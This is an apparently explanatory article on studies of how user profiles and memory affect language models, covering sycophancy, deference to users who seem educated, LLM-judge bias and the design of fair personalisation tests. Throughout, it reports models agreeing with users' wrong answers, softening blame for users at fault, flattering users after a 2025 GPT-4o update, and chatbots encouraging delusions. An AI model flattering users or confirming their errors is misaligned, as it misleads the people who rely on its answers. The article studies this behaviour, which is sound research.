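The changes come from a regression that also lets the effect vary with the student's gender and politics, neither of which made a significant difference. For Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini, the memory profile increased agreement far more than the conversations did, although it only condensed the same information. This is probably because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the response. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information itself. As in Akbulut's trial, giving the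 instruction with an empty profile would separate its effect from that of the information.

Sycophancy also rose when the researchers replaced the students' conversations with machine-written ones about facts and writing tasks, so some of the increase did not depend on information about the students. The rise was 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, the machine-written conversations had about the same effect as a student's own history. Llama's results are less reliable because many long contexts made it produce nonsense. The researchers excluded 38% of the students' histories and 55% of the machine-written ones for this reason.

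The ten scenarios also leave some doubt about how often agreement was wrong. ChatGPT had rewritten the Reddit posts to remove personal details so that any student could plausibly have sent them. The forum had judged the original posts, and the writer may seem less blameworthy without the damning details. Responses were limited to 75 words, which left little room for both sympathy and criticism. These features probably raised the baseline rates of agreement, but they can't explain why a memory profile changed the verdict on the same story.

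The students' histories contained nothing about their views on these conflicts. To test whether models shift towards views they can infer, Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. They did this with and without a student's conversations, and the students rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation was to their own politics.

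The conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a student judged that the model had guessed their politics very accurately, the explanations written with their history were a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when the model had made no guess. The account based on approval predicts this, since a model can lean towards a view only if it can infer roughly what that view is. This evidence is limited, though, because the same students rated both the guesses and the explanations, and the regression doesn't adjust for students who give high ratings to everything. Such students would produce some of the same pattern.

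It's also unclear whether this drift is a fault. The request was for any one policy, and a conservative student who gets a clear, accurate account of a conservative proposal hasn't been misled. It would be a fault if the model presented the proposal as uncontroversial or left out well-known objections because the student wouldn't like them. The students' ratings can't show whether either happened.

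### Warmer responses with the same answers

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) distinguishes affective alignment from epistemic alignment. In affective alignment, the model adapts the tone of its response, including through emotional validation and hedging. In epistemic alignment, it adapts the content by adopting the user's beliefs, accepting how the user frames a problem, or abandoning its own position.

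GPT-4o wrote 500 short descriptions of people, each based on a random combination of age, gender, education, income, personality and intelligence. Nine models answered personal questions with and without one of these descriptions, and an LLM judge decided which response had more of a given quality. The table shows how often the judge chose the response written with the description, so 50% means no difference.

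| Quality | Reddit conflicts where the user was at fault | Other personal questions |
|---|---|---|
| More emotional validation | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| More hedging | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing more | 50.9% | 26.8% |
| Holds the user more responsible | 50.3% | Not applicable |

In the Reddit conflicts, information about the user made responses gentler but didn't change how much blame they assigned. For the other personal questions, models challenged the user's framing more often when they had a description of the user. Kelley and Riedl think the traits gave the models material for a diagnosis. For instance, a model told that a user is anxious might answer a question about regretting purchases by suggesting that the purchases aren't the real problem. Whether this kind of disagreement helps depends on whether the diagnosis is right, which the study didn't measure.

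They then tested factual agreement with 999 difficult multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy from the MMLU-Pro test. When the user named a wrong option and said they strongly believed it, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. When the models also had a description of the user, the losses were 15 and 16 points. Most models agreed with the wrong answer about equally often with or without the description, but Mistral Small agreed less often on law questions when it had one (57.2% compared with 67.8%).

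With about 500 questions per subject, an effect of a few points would be undetectable in a single model. But the averages across all nine models differ by only one point, compared with about seven in SycoDrift. The user's stated opinion caused nearly all the harm, and information about who held it added almost nothing.

#### Why the results differ

Differences between the models can't be the main reason. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and in SycoDrift both models agreed inappropriately more often when given a matched profile. On MMLU-Pro, no model named in the results became significantly more likely to accept the wrong answer when given a description.

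The studies' different definitions of agreement explain more of the gap between their results. On MMLU-Pro, the models had to reply with a single letter, so they either chose the user's wrong answer or didn't. In SycoDrift, the models wrote freely, and the judge also counted an answer as agreement if it left out a needed objection or qualified it so heavily that it was no longer clear. Kelley and Riedl would class some of these answers as hedging, which did increase in their study. If a profile mainly makes models less likely to contradict people openly, it will raise the SycoDrift score without changing which letter a model picks.

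The descriptions also differed in their relevance to the question. Kelley and Riedl combined traits at random, so a description of a retired, introverted man would have no bearing on a question about police searches. Such descriptions resemble SycoDrift's mismatched profiles, which also had little effect. Neither study shows how a matched profile would affect multiple-choice answers. Researchers could test this by giving the models a profile of someone with a personal stake in the wrong answer.

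In personal conflicts, memory profiles made three of Jain's models much less likely to find fault with the user, while Kelley and Riedl's descriptions of the user didn't change how the models assigned blame. Both studies used stories from the same forum in which the user had behaved badly. Relevance can't explain the different results, because the information about the user was unrelated to the story in both. The most obvious difference is that Jain's models were instructed to personalise, while Kelley and Riedl gave theirs no guidance on how to use the description. Kelley and Riedl's models also had about 250 words for a response, enough to comfort users and still tell them they were wrong.

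Kelley and Riedl report that personalisation weakens a model's independence in debates. When a user disagreed with a model's argument, the judge rated the response written with a description of the user as more open in 72.6% of comparisons. But the judge's instructions defined openness largely as hedging and asking questions, so this is again mostly a change of tone.

They also staged ten-round debates in which one copy of the model Qwen3 challenged another. A description of the challenger didn't make the defender give up its position significantly more often. The defender gave way more often only when the challenger also built its arguments from invented personal experiences. Those arguments differ in content from the generic ones, so a defender might reasonably find some of them more persuasive, or might find personal experiences harder to contradict.

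### Deferring to users who seem educated

Another experiment steered Llama-2-13B-Chat, the model behind the dashboard described earlier, towards representing the user as educated or uneducated. It changed only this internal representation, so the wording of a profile could not have affected the results. In each of 1,000 conversations, the user had asked a school arithmetic question and the model had answered correctly. The user then insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason, for example claiming that the answer was $22 when it was $18.

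| Steering | How often the model adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Towards an uneducated user | 39% |
| None | 62% |
| In a random direction | About the same as with no steering |
| Towards an educated user | 97% |

Here, the model almost always confirms an educated user's mistake, but is much more likely to tell an uneducated user the truth. This contradicts the folk claim that people who seem clever get better answers.

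There is a reasonable objection to calling this a fault. People defer to experts, and a coding assistant that backs down for an experienced programmer but not for a complete beginner may be behaving sensibly. Suppose the model answers a fraction $m$ of problems correctly and the user a fraction $e$, and their mistakes are independent. If they give different answers and one of them is right, the probability that it's the user is

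$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + m(1-e)}$$

A model that gets 60% of problems right should usually defer to a user who gets 80% right, because in a disagreement the user is right 73% of the time. It should keep its own answer when it disagrees with a user who gets 50% right, since that user would be right only 40% of the time. Deferring only to the first user would produce more correct answers overall. The experiment can't show this benefit, because it includes only conversations in which the model was right.

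A follow-up test swapped the two answers, so that the model had made the mistake and the user corrected it. The model almost always accepted the correction when steered towards an educated user, but did so less readily when steered towards an uneducated one. Deference therefore helps educated users correct the model's mistakes, while less educated users who are right lose some of that benefit.

The best reply to the objection is that the model can redo the sum in a few lines instead of choosing whom to trust, which settles the matter for both kinds of user. Llama instead wrote shorter responses when it took the user to be educated, which suggests that it wasn't checking. Deference makes more sense when the model can't verify a claim, or when the user gives reasons or has seen evidence that the model hasn't.

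The case for deferring to the user also weakens as models improve. If the model in the example got 99% of problems right, the user who gets 80% right would be correct in only about 4% of disagreements. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may well keep their answers when a user disagrees. When one person gave Claude Opus 5 the $18 problem and insisted on $22, it recalculated, kept its answer and asked to see the user's working. A single exchange is weak evidence, though, and nobody has yet repeated the steering experiment on a current model. Steering can also change a model's representation of the user more than real conversations do, so the gap between 39% and 97% may exaggerate the effect of ordinary cues about education.

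### What the model assumes the user wants

A model's picture of the user includes what they want from the conversation. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) propose that models flatter people partly because they wrongly assume that people are asking for reassurance. For example, a user who writes "did I do something wrong?" may want comfort or an honest verdict, and which one they want can't be inferred from the words alone.

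The researchers asked several models to give the three most likely descriptions of the person who wrote a message. For messages about personal conflicts and problems, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". The researchers also had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as whether the user wants emotional support, wants information, is right, or has more information about the situation than the model.

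A model's description of its assumptions may not match what shapes its answers, as Llama's reports about users' ages showed. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models, then used the probes' directions to steer the models. Strengthening the assumption that the user wants validation or support made responses more validating and less direct. Strengthening the assumption that the user wants information or practical help made responses less validating and slightly more willing to challenge the user's framing. This is good evidence that something close to the stated assumption affects the response.

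In one contrary result, steering towards a user who wants objectivity made responses more evasive, perhaps because the model associated objectivity with avoiding a definite opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot to "be objective" may therefore get a balanced survey of views when they wanted a definite answer.

Steering towards a different assumption also reduced response quality less than steering directly against sycophancy. When the researchers steered against probes trained on sycophantic responses, an automatic quality score fell by more than half in some cases, compared with about 10% at most for the assumption probes over the range they recommend.

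The same steering had weak and inconsistent effects on factual questions and on questions containing false beliefs about cancer, which fits the MMLU-Pro results. A model's assumptions about what the user wants seem to determine how much comfort it offers, but have less influence on whether it identifies a false statement. Those assumptions can't help it correct a patient if it lacks the right information about cancer treatment. However, strengthening the assumption that the user knows more than the model lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions. This resembles the deference to educated users, and it suggests that models make more factual errors when they assume the user is knowledgeable than when they assume the user needs comfort.

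Cheng and colleagues also asked whether the assumption about validation is mistaken. Crowdworkers read messages written to seek validation implicitly. In 94% of cases they thought someone sending the message to another person mainly wanted reassurance or emotional support, but when they imagined sending it to an AI system, they expected that kind of support in only 58%. For the Reddit conflicts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The researchers suggest that models learn from conversations between people and don't adjust for what people expect of a machine.

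That explanation is plausible, but the two groups answered different questions. One group judged what another person was seeking, while the other said what they themselves would expect to receive. This could produce a gap even if people wanted the same things from AI as from other people. Another task with more closely matched wording also found that people expected more information and practical help from AI. Even so, people chose emotional support or reassurance in more than half of the responses for AI in the main comparison. A model that never assumed users wanted comfort would be wrong about many of them, so asking "do you want my honest opinion?" may work better than assuming either way.

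A model's assumptions about the user can also change during a conversation. Cheng and colleagues had models read eight very long transcripts from six people who had suffered serious psychological harm while chatbots encouraged their delusions. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini increasingly described the users as seeking support, companionship or validation, though Llama didn't. If a chatbot responds with more comfort and less correction, the user's next message may make it more likely to do so again. The transcripts are consistent with such a loop, but with only six people and no comparison group, they can't show that it caused the harm.

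### What training rewards

The weight on approval has to come from somewhere, and a common explanation is that human raters prefer responses that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three collections of human choices between responses. They subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable response from how often they preferred the more agreeable one:

| Collection | More agreeable preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable preferred | Difference |
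|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Human raters reward agreement only modestly, and often when the user is right. For valid factual claims, the difference in favour of agreement was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. It rose to 23.4 points when Chatbot Arena's users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For the same kind of claim, raters in Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly favoured disagreement. The tendency to reward flattery seems to depend on who does the rating and what they are rating, so developers could reduce it by choosing their data more carefully.

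A modest preference can matter because training repeats it many thousands of times. The researchers demonstrated this using LLM judges instead of people. They had Claude write grading instructions for 20 admirable qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony told the judge to reward responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong about the facts. A small Llama model trained to satisfy such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for versions trained to do the opposite. The gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. When 20 qualities were picked at random, the effect went in both directions, so the experiment shows how the problem can arise but doesn't establish how common it is.

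Preference fine-tuning also made replies more sycophantic in *PRISM-X*, and something similar happened in April 2025 in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on the 28th because it had made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

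The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial separately, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it released the update partly because the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it.

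OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It published no figures, and its update changed memory, ratings and training data together, so memory's contribution is unknown. Still, the statement fits later experiments, in which the effect of a user's history ranged from nothing in GPT-5.1 to 45 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI's first response to the episode included more personalisation. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised users a choice of default personalities and easier ways to shape the model's behaviour, reasoning that no single default could suit 500 million people. These controls differ from a stored profile because users can ask outright for criticism or less flattery, though those who enjoy flattery can just as easily ask for more.

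## Why reported gains exceed measured ones

The people who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update in advance seemed to like it, but their approval didn't show that its answers were good. Researchers studying personalisation can make a similar mistake when they accurately measure how personal a reply looks but report the result as a gain for the user. They may also take the profile from an invented person who displays every trait clearly, or use a language model as a judge that scores personal remarks highly. Each of these choices tends to favour the personalised reply.

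### From real conversations to a personalised reply

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) replaced synthetic data and LLM judges with real conversations and human raters at each of three stages of personalization. A system first extracts attributes (lasting facts about the user or their preferences) from earlier conversations, then chooses the ones that matter for a new request, and finally writes a reply that uses them.

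For the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B listed the attributes of 47 users from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and of 30 users from three synthetic collections. Three paid raters judged whether the conversations supported each of the 1,983 attributes. The share of attributes they found problems with was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones.

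GPT-5.4 sorted the doubtful attributes by cause. In 54% of cases, Llama had overgeneralised, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another 20%, the visible text didn't support the attribute. In 16%, Llama had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, for example by crediting the user with the five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter. Synthetic conversations probably cause fewer of these errors because the simulated user has a known trait and is supposed to reveal it.

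WildChat identifies users only by their internet address, so two people who share a connection can look like one user with a confusing history. That may explain some of the difficulty, though not the cover letter. Many of the errors were easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the raters' judgements and used it to send unsupported attributes back to Llama for revision. In a test on 250 attributes, the share that raters accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

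In the second stage, the raters and five language models marked which of 3,969 pairs of a user attribute and a request were ones where the attribute should affect the reply. Each rater marked about 20% of the pairs, and the models marked between 40% and 60%. Most of the pairs a model marked were ones the majority of raters had rejected. For example, one small model marked the user's creativity as relevant to a request to explain the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

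The models agreed with one another more than the raters did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement averaged 0.60 between models, 0.43 between raters, and 0.30 between a model and a rater. A researcher who checked one LLM judge against another would find reassuring agreement and miss that both select too much.

The 20% figure depends on who the raters were. After a pilot with seven people, the researchers dropped two whose answers were far from the others', then kept three who agreed with each other reasonably well. The requests also came from a separate collection, not from the users whose attributes they were paired with. People's own requests would probably relate more to their lives.

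In the third stage, the models received only the attributes that most raters had called relevant, so mistakes from the earlier stages couldn't affect the reply. The same three raters saw a personalised and a generic reply in random order. For each attribute, they rated their preference on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference and 5 a strong preference for the personalised reply. They rated 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than the generic ones.

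That headline sounds worse than the result was, because "no better" includes ties. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation. Replies by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a little above 3 on average, and personalisation made the replies of some open models worse. LLM judges rated the same kind of comparison much more favourably:

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with human ratings |
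|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

The raters' scores showed an advantage of 0.18 relative to the neutral point of 3, while the LLM judges' scores showed one of 0.41 to 1.02, between two and six times as large.

Llama's ratings were the most inflated, but they also correlated best with the raters'. A judge can rank replies roughly correctly and still rate them all too highly. The correlations are low, but the raters' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.33 on average. By a rough calculation, a fourth rater of the same kind would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of these three, so the best judges are not much worse than a human stranger at ranking replies. The inflated averages are a more serious problem for measuring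 whether personalisation helps.

The raters were strangers too, who knew each user only as a list of attributes and had chosen the relevant ones themselves. A real user might value a detail or resent an assumption that doesn't matter to a stranger. The third stage also covered only 80 items. It shows that three outsiders saw little benefit in these replies, but not how much the users would have seen.

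### What automatic judges reward

Some LLM judges rate replies higher when the personalisation is visible. But a reply can begin "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continue as it would have for anyone else. Zhang and colleagues found that several open models gave higher ratings to replies that explicitly mentioned an attribute of the user. The mention made almost no difference to human ratings (0.03 points), while Claude rated such replies 0.39 points lower.

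The models that mentioned attributes most often in their own replies also rewarded such mentions most as judges. That correlation (0.90) is uncertain because it comes from only five models, but it suggests that when the same model writes and scores replies, the scores may partly measure how well the replies match the model's own habits.

A model can even score higher for personalisation without any information about the user. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told Qwen3.5 27B to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no facts about them. An LLM judge of personalisation scored its reply 1.78, against 0.81 for an ordinary reply. The paper describes the scale as running from 1 to 10, but 0.81 falls below that range, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size. Including the same instruction in the generic condition would expose this kind of false gain.

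Real users can disagree with LLM judges about what suits them. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a system that writes literature reports for researchers. It infers a profile from papers the researcher has picked and suggests ways to adapt the report, such as adding a section on a particular topic. When LLM judges saw a synthetic user's profile, they preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones in 91–95% of comparisons. In a pilot study, five real researchers liked around 60% of each kind.

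All five did prefer the finished personalised reports to the ordinary system's reports. But they could edit their profiles and choose which suggestions to follow, so the personalised reports also reflected explicit requests. The advantage may have come from asking people what they wanted.

In a larger study, 21 researchers were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, suggestions and adapted parts of reports they reviewed. Their most common complaint about the suggestions was that they were too narrow. Balepur and colleagues then gave four LLM judges the same material, with examples, and asked them to predict which items each person had liked. None did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer. A better prompt or a specially trained judge might do better, but these judges already had definitions of each type of complaint, which is more help than most evaluations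 provide.

Few studies would detect such a failure. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology, and found that only two included a study with real end users.

### What a benchmark score means

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 8,298 test cases based on 200 invented people. In each case, a model sees a profile, a request and two replies, and has to choose the more personalised reply. Its score is how often it makes the same choice as human annotators. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise a personalised reply, but not that it can write one or that the user would be better off with it.

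The annotators played the person in the profile and chose the reply that was both more helpful and better suited to that person. They gave one verdict for both qualities, so a reply could win mainly because it was more useful to anybody. But their instructions warned against forcing personal details into a reply, so the benchmark doesn't simply reward as many details as possible.

In the easy pairs, a reply that suits the person competes with one that is more general or doesn't fit. In the hard pairs, both replies were written to similar standards. The best models agree with the annotators on about 90% of the easy pairs and 70% of the hard ones. Tao and colleagues also scored every reply for five general qualities, including verbosity, using a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how people would rate a reply. Picking the reply with the higher verbosity score matched the annotators'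 choice in 82–84% of easy pairs and 61–67% of hard ones.

Tao and colleagues conclude that personalisation is distinct from the five qualities because none of the five correlates much with being chosen across all replies. But pooling replies to different requests can hide a strong pattern among replies to the same request. Suppose one request gets replies of 50 and 60 words, another gets replies of 500 and 510, and annotators choose the longer reply both times. Length then predicts both choices, although its correlation with being chosen is only about 0.02 across the four replies.

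The benchmark also excludes pairs of rewritten replies on which the nine annotators agreed too little. This makes the correct answers more reliable but removes many cases in which personalisation makes no clear difference, so a score on the remaining pairs can't measure how often the user would notice a benefit.

For one training method in the same study, Tao and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs in which the reply written with the profile always counted as better than the reply written without it, together with some ordinary pairs. The smallest model's accuracy rose from chance to 86% on the easy pairs about specific people, but reached only 57% on the hard ones. If researchers used such a reward model to test whether profiles improve replies, the test would tend to show that they do, because the model's training data contained no example of a profile failing to improve a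 reply.

#### Making the preferences random

Spohn and colleagues designed their benchmark so that a generally impressive reply gains no advantage. Each simulated user $u$ has a writing style, described by a list $a_u$ whose entries are 1 for a trait such as enthusiasm, −1 for its opposite and 0 for traits that don't apply. A table of random numbers $C$ decides which styles of reply that user wants:

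$$p_u = C a_u \qquad r = \sum_j p_{u,j} J_j(y)$$

Here $p_{u,j}$ is how much the user wants quality $j$, such as persuasiveness, and $J_j(y)$ is an LLM judge's score for that quality in the reply $y$. The total $r$ is the reply's score for this user. The signs in $C$ are random, so enthusiastic users want persuasive replies in some runs and unpersuasive ones in others.

A model that ignores the user writes the same reply in both kinds of run, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other. Its average score is therefore zero, even if the judge is strongly biased towards persuasive writing. Against another reply written without the user's history, its reply should win half of the untied comparisons. A model can do better only by learning from other users' feedback which style goes with which preference.

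A study that measures only how well answers fit the user's style will miss any loss of accuracy. With Qwen3.5 27B, the best method, which predicts the preferred style from the user's earlier messages, won 64% of untied comparisons but lowered accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 4.5 on MMLU-Pro. Given the correct style, the model won 74% of untied comparisons, but its accuracy still fell by 6.2 and 2.5 points on the same benchmarks.

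The benchmark tests only whether a system can learn preferences. It assigns them from a random table, so it can't show whether real people have preferences of this kind or how much they care about them.

### What people are told, and how they ask

Human judges also have expectations. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues had 162 people work with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: reproducing an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. An introductory page either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same family.

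Before using the model, people in the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 in the undersold group. They also expected it to be more useful and easier to use (4.21 against 3.96 out of 5). After the three tasks, the gaps had narrowed, but the oversold group was still more favourable, even though by design its members had used weaker models on average.

The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used. The quality of someone's work also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. People's opinions improved when the model met their expectations and when they came to feel more capable of working with it.

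At one point, the paper places the first questionnaire before the introductory page. In that order, the page couldn't have caused the initial gap. But the gap in perceived intelligence would be very unlikely by chance ($p = 0.0009$), so the paper probably misstates the order. GPT-5 graded the finished work and agreed only modestly with human graders, so the study could have missed a small effect of the description on quality.

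A product that announces "I remember you" sets expectations. If users know which reply draws on their profile, their ratings may partly reflect their beliefs about personalisation in general. Not telling them which reply is personalised removes most of this influence, though they can still recognise it if it mentions, for example, their dog.

The wording of the requests can also decide which model seems better. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people try models on their own tasks and judge the results by feel. They automated this for four invented programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote standard coding problems as each programmer might pose them, and LLM judges compared two models' answers from that programmer's point of view. A correct program beat an incorrect one, and the judges'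 preferences decided the other comparisons.

These are GPT-5.1's win rates against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI:

| Version of the problem | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Rewritten for the programmer | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

Rewriting the request to show that it came from a beginner completely changed which model won, while a neutral paraphrase had almost no effect. The judges took the beginner's point of view throughout, so the change came from the request. GPT-5.1 tended to answer the original problems briefly, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote more like a tutor. GPT-5.1 can also write an explanation when the request makes clear that a beginner wants one.

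This shows how much a ranking of models can depend on the way people ask, but it doesn't measure a gain from modelling the user. The rewritten problems were longer and added context, constraints and a preferred style, so the person asking and the text of the question both changed, as they do when experts and beginners ask their own questions. Both models also received the same rewritten problem, and nobody compared an answer written with a user's profile to the best answer without one.

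Human annotators agreed with the LLM judges on 89% of their comparisons for the original problems. For the rewritten problems, they checked only eight sampled comparisons, and agreement was too low to support a conclusion. Only the LLM judges' ratings therefore support the reversal in the table.

### A fair test of personalisation

A fair test would use people's own requests and have the same model answer each one three times, once with that person's profile, once with another participant's profile, and once with no profile. The wording of each request would stay the same, so any difference in the replies would come from the profile or from chance variation in the model's writing. SycoDrift used mismatched profiles in the same way.

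| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Matched profile and no profile | The whole effect of giving the model this user's information |
| Matched and mismatched profile | The effect of having the right person's information instead of the wrong person's |
| Mismatched profile and no profile | The effect of extra text, plus any harm from wrong facts |

Whether personalisation helps should be judged by comparing answers that use a matched profile with answers that use no profile. Comparing matched with mismatched profiles can exaggerate the gain, as it did with the pump explanations.

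All three versions need the same general instructions, and the generic model should be allowed to ask for any necessary fact that is missing. The researchers should sample requests from ordinary use rather than keeping only those where the profile changed the reply most.

Length accounted for much of the difference between models in *PRISM-X*, so it needs separate treatment. Kelley and Riedl required replies within a task to be of similar length, randomised their order, and tested whether the personalised reply won significantly more or less than 50% of the time. This is a good basic design, but an expert may prefer a personalised reply because it is shorter. Researchers could run the comparison twice, once with equal lengths and once with the model free to choose the length. The difference between the results would show how much of the gain depends on length.

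The person who made the request should judge which reply they prefer, without being told how the model produced each one, and should be able to call a tie. Simulated users can't yet replace real ones, because the simulations in *PRISM-X* predicted individual preferences poorly. Researchers could also ask participants to guess which reply used their profile, to check whether personal remarks gave it away.

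Someone other than the user has to judge correctness, because people often ask a question when they don't know the answer. An expert could mark each reply without knowing which one the user preferred. The expert would need any personal facts that affect the right answer, such as the user's other medicines. Without them, a correct personalised answer might look wrong, as it could in the student-advising study.

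Researchers should report correctness and preference separately. Suppose users prefer the personalised reply in 56% of untied comparisons, but personalised replies are correct 88% of the time and generic replies 91%. A combined score could show this as an improvement or a decline, depending on the weights. With separate results, a developer can see that the profile makes replies more pleasing but less accurate, and can look for a way to keep them pleasing without losing accuracy.

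#### How many comparisons it takes

Small gains need surprisingly large studies. Suppose people really prefer the personalised reply in a share $p$ of untied comparisons. The number of independent comparisons needed to distinguish $p$ from an even split is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty if there were none. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With $p = 0.55$, the numerator is about 1.398. Dividing by 0.05 gives 27.96, and squaring that gives about 780.

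| True win rate | Untied comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

The last row matches the result in *PRISM-X*, which estimated that the individually fitted model beat the pooled one 51% of the time. That experiment had 530 people and four rounds each, so at most 2,120 such comparisons, although its ratings out of 100 carry more information than a simple choice. The third stage of Zhang's study had 80 items, and with 80 independent choices a researcher could reliably detect only a win rate of about 65% or higher.

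If people call one pair in five equally good, a study needs about 975 comparisons to get 780 without ties. Repeated judgements by the same person also provide less information than judgements by different people, because someone who likes one personalised reply will probably like the next. The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgements by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of judgements per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With ten judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Detecting a 55% win rate then takes about 1,480 untied judgements from 148 people, and detecting a 52% win rate takes about 9,300 from 930.

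Testing correctness can take even more requests, because only those where exactly one of the two replies is right help to compare them. If that happens with one request in ten, researchers need 7,800 requests to get 780 informative ones. Using questions that a computer can mark makes this practical, but they tend to be the ones where a profile helps least.

LLM judges can supply thousands of comparisons at little cost, enough for a small bias to produce a statistically significant result. Suppose people have no preference, but a judge's bias towards personal remarks raises the personalised reply's win rate to 55%. A study with 780 comparisons would report a significant gain about 80% of the time, and more comparisons would make that false result more likely. To correct for the bias, researchers would first have to measure it by asking the actual users to judge a sample of the same pairs.
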